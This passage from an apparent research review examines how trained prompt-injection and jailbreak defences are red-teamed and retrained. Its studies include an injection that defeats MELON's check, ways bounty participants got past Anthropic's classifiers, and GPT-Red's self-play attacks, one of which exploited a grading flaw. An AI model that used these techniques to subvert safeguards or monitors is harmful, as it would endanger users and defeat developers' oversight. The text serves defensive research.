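When Perez and colleagues looked for leaked personal information, they found 825 different US social security numbers in the chatbot's replies. An outsider would have had no easy way to tell which were real. The researchers searched the chatbot's training data and found 32 of the numbers there. Of these, 31 appeared to be fake, such as 123-45-6789, and one was potentially real. The replies also contained 5,696 different email addresses, 749 of which had exact matches in the training data.

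This was the general text from which the chatbot had learned language, not a collection of attacks used to train a defence. The data helped the team more in interpreting its results than in producing them. A team testing a trained defence could similarly use the training data to check whether each successful attack resembles anything in it. If it does, the defence failed to learn from examples it had; if not, the training data probably has a coverage gap, which needs a different fix.

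Internal teams can also test without rate limits and fix problems before release. But outsiders need only one attack to work, and they may look for a kind of harm that the internal team never considered. Because internal and external teams differ in so many ways besides access to the training data, comparing their results can't show how much that access helps an attacker.

### Knowing the design of a defence

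The closest controlled comparison of attackers with different knowledge involves MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. MELON protects an assistant against prompt injections by running it twice. In the first run, the assistant works on the user's request. In the second, MELON replaces the request with an instruction to summarise the emails or files that the assistant read. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from the emails or files rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

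The search attack had no information about this check at first, but still succeeded in 76% of cases. By chance, it found injections that worked in the first run and had no effect in the second. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacking model full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. The model quickly found that an injection could instruct any system writing a summary to ignore the rest, and the success rate rose to 95%.

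With 80 cases in each run, the difference of 19 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 8 to 30, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The change is larger relative to the number of attacks MELON still stopped. It stopped the attack in about 19 cases against the uninformed attacker and in 4 against the informed one, so knowledge of the design removed about four-fifths of the remaining protection.

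That result concerns MELON's design, since MELON isn't a trained defence and has no attack dataset to reveal. An attacker who learns about the second run knows exactly what to avoid, whereas a reader of 50,000 training examples gets only hints about where a classifier may be weak. A guardrail's training data might therefore help an attacker much less than MELON's code did. It could also help more, if the guardrail has a large gap that uninformed attackers rarely find.

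In the same paper, every attacker trained by reinforcement learning received the methodology section of the paper describing its target defence. For trained defences such as StruQ and Circuit Breakers, that section probably explains how the developers produced their training attacks, so these attackers may have known what kind of attacks the defence was trained on. Nasr and colleagues don't report running the attackers without that section, so we can't tell how much it helped.

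### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game that varied access to training data. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that had the training data found the objective, while the team without it failed.

This is weak evidence that access to the training data helps attackers. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. The teams also had different access to the model itself, so the failure may have had nothing to do with the data. Their task was to diagnose the model rather than attack it, and a team can find the cause of a model's behaviour directly in the training data, while an attacker who has studied the data still has to write an attack that works. The game does suggest that skilled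 people can find useful information in a large training set in a limited time, which an informed red team would also have to do.

### How Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers

The largest published red-teaming exercises on trained defences targeted Anthropic's guardrails against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first of them.

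Nearly all the attack examples came from language models. Anthropic's staff wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. The chemistry version allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote questions covering each category, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers removed accidental refusals and made more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. For the system the red team attacked, they also had a model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Finally, they added a large pool of harmless text.

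Sharma and colleagues used their knowledge of this process to assemble a test set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques and transformations they had left out of the training examples, including some designed to get past classifiers. A later version of the guardrails, trained to block chemical-weapons information, stopped over 95% of these attempts, while the model without guardrails stopped 14%. This is a simple form of testing with the training data, because the people who wrote the attacks knew what the data lacked. But the attacks were fixed in advance and were new mainly to the input classifier. A second classifier checks the main model's answers, which may closely resemble the training examples however the attacker disguised the question.

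### The first red-teaming programme

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues define as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions their method got the model to answer. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

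An answer passed if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Another language model judged this against a list of points a full answer would cover. For most of the programme, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they describe it as over 3,000 hours.

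No report answered all ten questions at the half-detail standard, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six questions across all their reports.

These results came from a system so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product. The top participants also owed much of their success to weaknesses in the grading. Some reworded a dangerous question as an innocent one and got general information that happened to match the list. Others got very long answers that covered many points simply because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

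In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for about a week. Four people got it to answer all eight questions, and at least one of them used a universal jailbreak.

### Four later systems

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar programmes on four systems, with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a weakness as serious if it let an attacker get answers to more than five of the eight questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

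| System | Queries by red-teamers | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None at full detail |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

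The first row shows a newer version of the design that nobody had fully broken in the original programme. It refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for it, which took an average of 27 hours to find by their own estimates. The looser threshold probably explains much of the difference, although larger rewards and more experienced attackers may have contributed.

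The production version looks best, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of revealing one or none if weaknesses occurred independently. The production version's programme also took an estimated 1,736 hours, much less than the original programme.

The third row shows how much a result depends on who is attacking. No participant found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions about as detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote doesn't describe what these experts knew about the system.

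### What the participants knew

Neither paper reports giving participants the training data. Anthropic described the system's architecture to participants in the first programme. In the programmes for the last two systems in the table, participants also received sample questions with the lists used to grade the answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the submissions.

These participants knew more than a typical outsider but less than a team with the dataset would. They learned from the grading lists which details counted as harmful, much as an attacker could from the labels in a training set. Participants in the later programmes could also have read the chemistry constitution, which Sharma and colleagues had published by then. A reader could use it to generate examples like Anthropic's and train a surrogate, but would need a model that would write harmful answers, and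 the paper omits some details of the process for security reasons.

It is hard to guess how the dataset would have helped attackers. Some of the most important weaknesses in the first system came from its structure. Its output classifier received the answer without the question, so attackers got the main model to answer in riddles or replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. They could discover this weakness by experimenting or by thinking about the architecture, and a list of training examples might have distracted them from it. But a participant who could see which disguises the training examples included might have needed less than 27 hours to find one that was missing.

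### An experiment that would isolate the data

None of these studies gave a defence's training data to some teams and withheld it from comparable teams. Such an experiment would be simple to design, though expensive to run.

The researchers would choose a trained defence and leave it unchanged until the experiment ended. The target should be harmless and easy to check with a program, such as getting a model to reveal a PIN. Participants could then read the whole dataset safely, and nobody could win by writing a long answer that fools the grader.

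Each team would first attack a practice defence. The researchers would then pair teams with similar results and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the training data. If teams could choose, the more experienced ones might be more likely to ask for the data, and their skill would look like an effect of having it.

Both groups would have the same description of the defence, feedback, number of hours and number of queries, and time spent reading the data would count towards the hours. A third group could receive a similar public dataset. In Suciu and colleagues' experiment on Android apps, similar examples gave attackers most of the benefit of the real ones. If that also holds for language models, keeping the real dataset secret provides very little protection.

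The main result would be the share of teams in each group that break the defence. The researchers should also record the time and the number of queries each team needs for its first success, because the data might make attackers faster without helping more of them succeed. Teams that never succeed should be included in that analysis as "no success by hour 40". Otherwise a group with one quick success and nine failures would look better than a group with ten slower successes.

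Finally, people who don't know which group an attack came from would sort the successful attacks by technique. If only the informed teams find a technique, and it is missing from the training data, reading the data probably led them to a coverage gap. If both groups find the same techniques, the data mainly saves attackers time. Both groups need the same number of teams, because more teams find more techniques.

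### How many teams it would take

Let $p_1$ be the success rate without the data and $p_2$ the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

teams. The formula is rough for small groups and ignores the pairing, which should reduce the number somewhat.

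| Success without the data | Success with the data | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20 |
| 76% | 95% | 50 |
| 30% | 50% | 91 |
| 1% | 5% | 282 |

The first row needs 40 teams. If each team is one person working for 40 hours, the total is 1,600 hours, slightly less than Anthropic's attackers spent on the production system. The second row uses the two success rates from the MELON comparison. The third needs 182 people, and the first Constitutional Classifiers programme had about 183 active participants. A large developer could therefore run this experiment within a programme it already planned to fund, by giving the training data to a random half of the participants.

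The last row is the difficult one because a strong defence produces too few successes to compare. The researchers could instead count partial successes, such as the number of target questions each team gets answered. Comparing times to first success has the same problem, because the precision of the comparison depends on the number of successes, not the number of teams. Detecting a doubling of the hourly success rate would take about 66 successes in total.

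A cheaper design would have every team attack two defences, with the training data for only one of them. Researchers could then compare each team's results with and without the data, but they would have to vary the order because people learn from the first attempt. The result would still apply only to the defences tested, so two small experiments on different kinds of defence might be more useful than one large one.

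Language models could also act as the attackers in a pilot, with the dataset included in only some of the prompts. Hundreds of runs would cost less than paying a few dozen people. But people might make better use of the dataset than a model would, so it could still help human attackers even if the pilot showed no difference.

### Publishing or withholding the data

The best argument for publishing a defence's training data is that outsiders can find faults in it. They can check for wrong labels, missing languages and leaked test prompts, which a score doesn't show. Developers who prefer secrecy can reply that attackers will read the data too. They can also cite Perez and colleagues' point that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attack. A developer can get much of the benefit of publishing by showing the data privately to a few reviewers, but the developer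 would choose those reviewers, and a small group is more likely to share blind spots.

Publishing the training data also lets other researchers repeat the work. Without it, nobody outside the company can retrain the defence with one family of attacks left out, or tell whether a good score comes from testing on prompts similar to those it was trained on. However, published examples soon end up in the training data of other models, which makes them useless as a test. That is a reason to keep a separate private test set, but the training data can still be published.

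A third argument is that secrecy is weak protection, since outsiders have several ways to get the data and, under Kerckhoffs's principle, developers should assume that attackers already have it. The reply is that weak protection can still be worth having. Attackers who don't know which attacks the training data leaves out may need several attempts to find one that works, and a developer who suspends accounts after a few failed attacks can stop them before they do.

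The main argument for withholding the training data is that an attacker without it needs more time and queries to find an attack that works. How much this helps depends on whether anything limits the search. It may help considerably when the attacker has to go through a monitored product. It helps much less when the attacker can download the guardrail and test it privately, or when a search without inside knowledge already succeeds three times in four, as it did against MELON.

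Withholding can also give the developer time to find and fix gaps before attackers know about them. Perez and colleagues consider acting first perhaps the most important advantage of an internal red team. But this helps only if the developer uses the time, and a company whose data nobody else can see is under little pressure to do so. Nasr and colleagues make a related argument for publishing their attacks. They say that without public testing tools, people will keep deploying defences that only appear robust. Their argument applies less well to a dataset, because outsiders can test a defence without its training data.

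Some defences are trained on data that is too dangerous to publish. Anthropic's training set included harmful answers about weapons, written by a model without safety training, and publishing them would reveal the information the guardrail is meant to protect. Sharma and colleagues blanked out parts of an example answer even in their own paper. Training data for tasks about hidden PINs or unwanted emails doesn't carry this risk.

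Developers often compromise by publishing only part of the data, but they should consider which part would help attackers most. A table showing the number of examples in each language and category could be more useful than the examples themselves to someone looking for coverage gaps, even though it contains no attacks.

The case for publishing the training data seems clearly stronger when the data is harmless and anyone can download the guardrail, because secrecy then delays attackers very little and hinders outside researchers a lot. Withholding the data from the public is reasonable for a closed guardrail trained on dangerous material, but the developer can still give a red team supervised access, with the most dangerous answers removed. Nasr and colleagues already urge companies to tell their human red-teamers about every defence in the system, and for a trained defence it would make sense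 to include the training data.

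## Retraining on the attacks that were found

When a red team or an automated search breaks a trained defence, the developer usually adds the successful attacks to the training data and retrains it. The new version nearly always resists those attacks. Whether it also resists attacks nobody has tried yet, as the developer hopes, depends a lot on how the training attacks were produced.

### Fixed collections and the min-max objective

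A developer who trains on a fixed collection looks for the weights $w$ that make the attacks in it fail as often as possible. If $p_w(a,g)$ is the probability that attack $a$ achieves task $g$ against a defence with weights $w$, the objective is

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\,[\,p_w(a,g)\,]$$

Retraining on the attacks that were found turns the static score into a training target. Once the defence resists every attack in the collection, it learns very little from more training on them.

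Online adversarial training aims at the adaptive score instead:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\max_{a \in R_g(B)} p_w(a,g)\Big]$$

For every task, the attacker looks for the attack that works best against the current version of the model, and the developer adjusts the weights to make that attack fail. The attacker then searches again. This is called a *min-max objective* because the developer minimises what the attacker maximises.

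The idea became standard in image classification after Madry, Makelov and colleagues published *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* in 2017. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and with $\ell$ as the classifier's error, their objective is

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell(w;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The attacker may add any change $\delta$ to the pixels that is no larger than $\varepsilon$. For each image, training follows the gradient for several steps to find a change that increases the classifier's loss, then updates the classifier on the altered image. A classifier trained this way resists small pixel changes much better, but it may still fail if someone rotates the image, because training did not include rotations.

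For language models this limit is more serious. Text has no natural $\varepsilon$, and nobody has a search that reliably finds the worst attack. If the training attacker finds $\hat a_g$ for task $g$, training lowers $p_w(\hat a_g, g)$, and all we know is that

$$p_w(\hat a_g, g) \;\le\; \max_{a \in R_g(B)} p_w(a,g)$$

The left side can reach zero while the right side stays at one. The defence therefore becomes resistant to the attacks that the search found and to others that are similar enough. Only a test can show how far that resistance extends.

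The training objective also needs a term for usefulness. For prompt injection, developers often reward the model only when it completes the user's task and ignores the attacker's.

### A larger collection that didn't help

Many trained defences learned from a few hand-written templates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which introduced RETA, gives this as one reason why they fail against attackers who adapt. Using a program to generate thousands of attacks may not solve the problem, because the attacks may all rely on the same few techniques.

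*PIPETTE* tested this with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. It ran each tool against an undefended Qwen3-4B on 560 simulated tasks and saved every injection that worked. PISmith's attacks succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer's succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

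The team then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both copies on the same 40 tasks from AgentDojo. These tasks were hard to defend, because fixed attacks had already worked on all of them against the undefended model. Each copy faced one fixed attack and two adaptive searches, and the team reported whichever did best. Attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

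With so few tasks, that gap is rather uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.475 - 0.275 \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.475 \times 0.525}{40} + \frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{40}} \;=\; 0.20 \pm 0.21$$

or about −1 to 41 percentage points, so chance could just about explain it. Comparing the two copies task by task might narrow the interval, since both faced the same tasks. But the calculation also ignores the differences that would appear if the team repeated the training, and these would widen it.

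The team repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, in which the model learns to imitate what it would have done had there been no injection. It also added a third collection, which its own attack tool produced. The table shows the success rate of the best of the three attacks:

| Model and training method | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
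|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 47.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 12.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 27.5% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |

Apart from the first row, PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks out of 40. The Llama rows hardly test the effect of size, because the two tools found almost the same number of injections for that model (1,783 and 1,671). In the remaining two rows, the larger collection did better in one and worse in the other. The claim that a larger collection can make a model less robust therefore depends on a single comparison. The table better supports the weaker claim that nearly 3,000 extra working attacks brought no clear benefit.

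### Rewarding new techniques

The team's explanation is that both tools kept rewording a few techniques, much as the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained kept producing variants of one question. Suppose ten techniques work against a model, and a collection of 7,000 injections uses only three of them. Training on that collection could block those three while the other seven still work.

Both tools already tried to encourage variety, but they measured it by wording. Two injections can share almost no words and still use the same trick, such as pretending that the user's task is finished. RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

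PIPETTE's attack tool measures variety by technique. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program condenses thousands of these descriptions into a list of 32 recurring techniques. Another language model then rates how completely the list explains each new injection, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. If $E$ is that rating and $s$ is 1 when the injection works and 0 when it doesn't, the attacker earns a bonus of

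$$r = s\,(1 - E)$$

A successful attack that uses a familiar technique earns almost no bonus, and nonsense earns none because it doesn't work. The tool rebuilds its list of familiar techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to them.

To check whether narrow coverage explained the poor results, the team rated how well each tool's techniques accounted for an attack type that none of the tools had used. With Qwen3-4B, the rating levelled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. PISmith's rating stopped improving early or drifted down. The team acknowledges that nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement, and that narrow coverage may not be the only cause.

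Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest success rate in all four rows of the table. Its collections were also the largest, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of variety from that of size. But size is unlikely to explain the result, because on Qwen3-4B PIPETTE found only 16% more injections than PISmith, yet the number of tasks hijacked after reinforcement fell from 19 to 8.

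The imitation rows overstate how much protection the training gives. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before imitation training on PISmith's attacks and 16.5% after. An agent that completes so few tasks will also carry out fewer injections, whether or not it has learned to recognise them.

### PIPETTE against two adaptive searches

The complete PIPETTE method also requires the model to write down, before each action, whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether each action it plans serves the user's task. Training also rewards each word that the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it.

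Fixed AgentDojo attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on three of the four models the team trained, and 2.2% of the time on the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Against adaptive attackers, which had about 250 tries per task, the team tested three models on the 40 hard tasks:

| Model | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MetaSecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
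| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The tree search branches out from several first attempts and drops the weakest. The genetic search is the one that Nasr and colleagues used.

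The Qwen3.6-27B results show why a developer needs an adaptive test to choose between retrained models. SecOPD, another trained defence, teaches a model to act as it would without the injection. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded at similar rates against SecOPD (0.52%) and PIPETTE (0.48%). The genetic search hijacked SecOPD on 12 of the 40 tasks and PIPETTE on 2, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

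The figures for PIPETTE probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do. The model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. The sample is also small, so 4 successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 4% to 23%.

PIPETTE collected its attacks once, against the undefended model, and didn't search again as the defence improved, so it also isn't online adversarial training. The team's practical reason is that a hardened model might fail too rarely for the attacker to learn anything in a second round. The team accepts that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after retraining.

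### Attacks written while the defence learns

OpenAI's IH-Challenge, from March 2026, updates the attacks during training. It teaches a model to follow the instruction from the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. The company that provides the model ranks first, followed by the developer who builds a product with it, the user, and finally any text that a tool returns.

Guo and colleagues kept the task outlines and checking programs fixed while a language model without safety training wrote new attacks against the current version of the defence. The attacking model did not learn, but its attacks still became harder because it wrote them against a defence that kept improving.

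The tasks are deliberately easy. If they weren't, an attacker could win by making the task itself harder, for instance by turning a short counting exercise into one with thousands of words. Training would then penalise the defence for counting badly and teach it nothing about attacks.

Average robustness across 16 fixed evaluations rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%, though the training tasks didn't include prompt injections against agents. Robustness rose only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, and didn't improve on one internal set of conflicts between system and developer instructions.

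OpenAI also paid 127 remote workers in the United States to attack the model, letting them refine their attacks as they went. Everyone who broke a task split its prize, usually $510, so attackers earned most from tasks that few others could break and gained nothing by passing on a working attack. Attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the retrained model. Their success rate fell to 7.1% when OpenAI added an *output monitor*, a second copy of the model that reads each reply and blocks any that break the rules.

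Each version faced about 270 tasks, so the estimated drop from retraining is fairly precise, at 24.5 points with an interval of about 18 to 31. The further drop from the monitor is 4.6 points, with an interval of about 0 to 10. Both intervals should be wider, because many people attacked the same kinds of task.

The red-teamers invented their own attacks, but they used them on 19 types of task that were all in the training set. The test shows that the retrained model resists new ways of getting at a PIN or a banned word, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers who want something the training never covered. OpenAI then published the dataset, including the checking programs. Guo and colleagues don't report giving it to the red-teamers, so the 11.7% may be too low for attackers who can now read the tasks and practise on them.

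OpenAI's own trained attacker did practise on them, and its success rate kept rising, though much more slowly with the output monitor in place. On fixed attacks, the monitor and similar additions had done little for the retrained model, and some had made it worse, so a developer who looked only at those attacks might well have removed the monitor.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

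IH-Challenge always kept one side fixed during training. *Self-play* trains both sides at once, and OpenAI has used it on a much larger scale for prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of other OpenAI models. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

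Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web. The program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, for instance a search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as stealing a key. The attacker tries injections on the defending model and submits one. If that injection breaks the rules of the exercise, the attacker earns nothing. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward if the injection works, and the defender earns one if it ignores the injection and finishes the task. Both models then learn from the result.

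GPT-Red can change a single tool response or a few unprotected files. It normally sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace. It can query the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response. It often also sees the probability the defender assigned to each word, which very few real attackers would know, but it doesn't see the defender's weights.

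Self-play also produced narrow attacks, like the tools that the PIPETTE team tested. With only one defender to train against, early versions of GPT-Red tended to settle on one class of attack. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single technique would beat them all. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

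They also compared self-play with simpler training methods, using a smaller model and IH-Challenge tasks. One defender trained against a fixed attacker that couldn't query it, one against a fixed attacker that could, and one by self-play. The self-play defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks held out of training. This is the clearest evidence that a learning attacker trains a defender better than a fixed one does, although it covers only instructions that a user types directly to the model.

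Self-play makes mistakes in the checking program more harmful, because the attacker learns to look for them. In one example, a model had instructions not to use emojis or symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that such tricks are common. If a developer doesn't remove them, the defence could learn to refuse harmless requests in Chinese.

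### How GPT-5.6 did

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to generate injections for the training of GPT-5.6. So GPT-5.6 seems to have learned mainly from a finished attacker's output. Wallace and colleagues tested it in several ways:

| Attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Did the attacker adapt to it? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and attacks in domains or datasets held back | The attacks or the settings | Apparently not | From 11% to just under 50% |
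| GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | The scenarios | Yes | Under 4% of attempts |
| Attacks that people wrote in that competition | The attacks | No | None, after correcting one grading error |
| Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | The particular attacks | No | 4.1% (94.8% on GPT-5.1) |

The highest rates come from attacks that didn't adapt, but OpenAI chose those attacks because they had worked well before. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs programs, entirely out of the training. Some of the supposed failures are errors in the labels or the grading. Even so, these results suggest that resistance carried over only partly to strong attacks and unfamiliar settings.

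GPT-Red produced the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on and was also the attacker in the adaptive test. Its success rate of under 4% shows that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks, but an attacker that uses other strategies might succeed more often.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, and that about 3.8% of stronger injections still work on GPT-5.6 Sol. The 84% and 3.8% figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, while the second counts single attempts and would rise with repeated attempts. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) gives a lower figure, 0.05% of attempts, for injections that a user types directly.

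OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. Using scenarios and attacks from an outside competition protects against a test set that happens to suit the model, but it doesn't replace testing by an outside attacker. The comparison with GPT-5.1 also can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI had been training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2.

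Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, report a much less flattering result from outside OpenAI. They attacked GPT-5.6-Luna, another model in the series, with X-Teaming, a method that builds up a jailbreak over several turns of conversation. The attack succeeded 56.7% of the time, which was still the lowest rate among the leading commercial and open models they tried. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because these were jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns. Zheng and colleagues also had an interest in the result, because they were comparing these models with a defence of their own.

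### Repeating the cycle

That defence, ReSI, repeats the cycle of attacking and retraining. In each round, three automated methods attack the current model, and an automated system tries different ways of training on the successful attacks. A retrained model replaces the current one only if it is safer, follows instructions nearly as well and doesn't refuse many more harmless requests. If none meets these conditions, the process stops.

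Zheng and colleagues measure those losses against the original model rather than the previous round. This is sensible because small losses add up. A model that lost 1% of its ability in each of ten rounds would pass a lenient check against the previous round every time, but end up about 10% worse.

The training data can also include examples from earlier rounds, so that the model keeps its old defences while it learns new ones. On average over four models, the success rate of X-Teaming, an adaptive attack, fell from 86.0% to 31.5%, although none of the training attacks came from X-Teaming. That is a large improvement, but nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded.

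### What to check after retraining

A developer should keep every attack that has worked and rerun them all on the new version, because retraining can weaken resistance that the old version had. Each attack needs several tries, because a third of the repeats that Jain and colleagues ran failed even on an unchanged model. At that rate, an attack that still works would fail three times in a row only about 4% of the time if the tries were independent.

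The test also needs families of attack that the developer set aside before collecting any training data. OpenAI's choice to hold back a whole field, agentic coding, is a good example to follow.

The most important check is a new adaptive attack on the retrained model. The old attacks exploited weaknesses in the old model, and the new one may have different weaknesses. The tester should start the search from scratch and also run it on the old model with the same budget, so that the success rates are comparable. The search should use a different attacking method from the one that produced the training data, because otherwise the test mainly measures how well the defence has learned to stop that one method. PIPETTE trained on attacks from a model trained with reinforcement learning and tested with two kinds of search.

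Testing on harmless inputs that resemble attacks shows whether the defence now mistakes too many of them for attacks. For prompt injection, these inputs are documents that legitimately contain instructions, such as an invoice that explains how to pay. IH-Challenge includes training tasks in which the model has a password that isn't secret and should reveal it on request. The retrained model's score rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on new tasks of this kind, but barely changed on similar tasks from another dataset, going from 0.91 to 0.90. Shire and Kim's detectors showed much the same pattern, so some of the test cases should come from a different source than the training data.

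Retraining may also weaken a model's ordinary abilities, so these are worth checking alongside the attack success rate. Guo and colleagues' model kept its scores on science and mathematics questions but did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI found no loss of ability or increase in needless refusals in GPT-5.6. Small changes can be noise here too. With PIPETTE, the share of ordinary tasks Qwen3-4B completed rose from 61.9% to 64.9%, but that is a difference of only three tasks out of 97.

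### How much retraining has helped

Training on attacks found by a searching attacker has clearly made adaptive attacks less successful, at least in the developers' own tests. PIPETTE cut the success rate of the genetic search by 86% to 93%, depending on the model. IH-Challenge cut the success rate of paid human attackers by about two-thirds, and ReSI cut that of X-Teaming by a little over 60%. GPT-5.6 may have improved by as much or more, but there is no version trained without GPT-Red's attacks to compare it with.

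MetaSecAlign, by contrast, was trained on fixed templates. This training cut the success rate of Nasr and colleagues' search by only 4%. It cut the success rate of the PIPETTE team's weaker version of that search by 29%, but that was a drop from 7 successes to 5. The newer defences' advantage may also shrink against a stronger search, since none of them has a published result against one as strong as Nasr and colleagues', which broke MetaSecAlign.

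It is less clear which feature of the newer training matters most. Variety in the attacks probably matters more than their number, though the evidence comes mainly from small tests by one team. Updating the attacks as the defence learns seems to help further, judging by OpenAI's comparison of self-play with fixed attackers. But large improvements don't require updating, because PIPETTE achieved the largest one with attacks collected in a single round.

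## Turning test results into a claim about deployment

A company about to release a defended assistant wants to know how often attackers will succeed against it. A test measures only how often certain attacks succeeded on certain tasks within a certain budget. To estimate the success rate in deployment from the test result, the company first has to work out how repeated attempts affect the score.

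### Success over repeated attempts

The human red-teaming of IH-Challenge allows a check on the formula $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds when each has probability $p$, because Guo and colleagues report success rates both per attempt and per task:

| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts per task | Tasks broken, by the formula | Tasks broken, as measured |
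|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 1.5% | 32.84 | 39% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R (retrained) | 0.4% | 52.39 | 19% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with output monitor | 0.2% | 43.08 | 8% | 7.1% |

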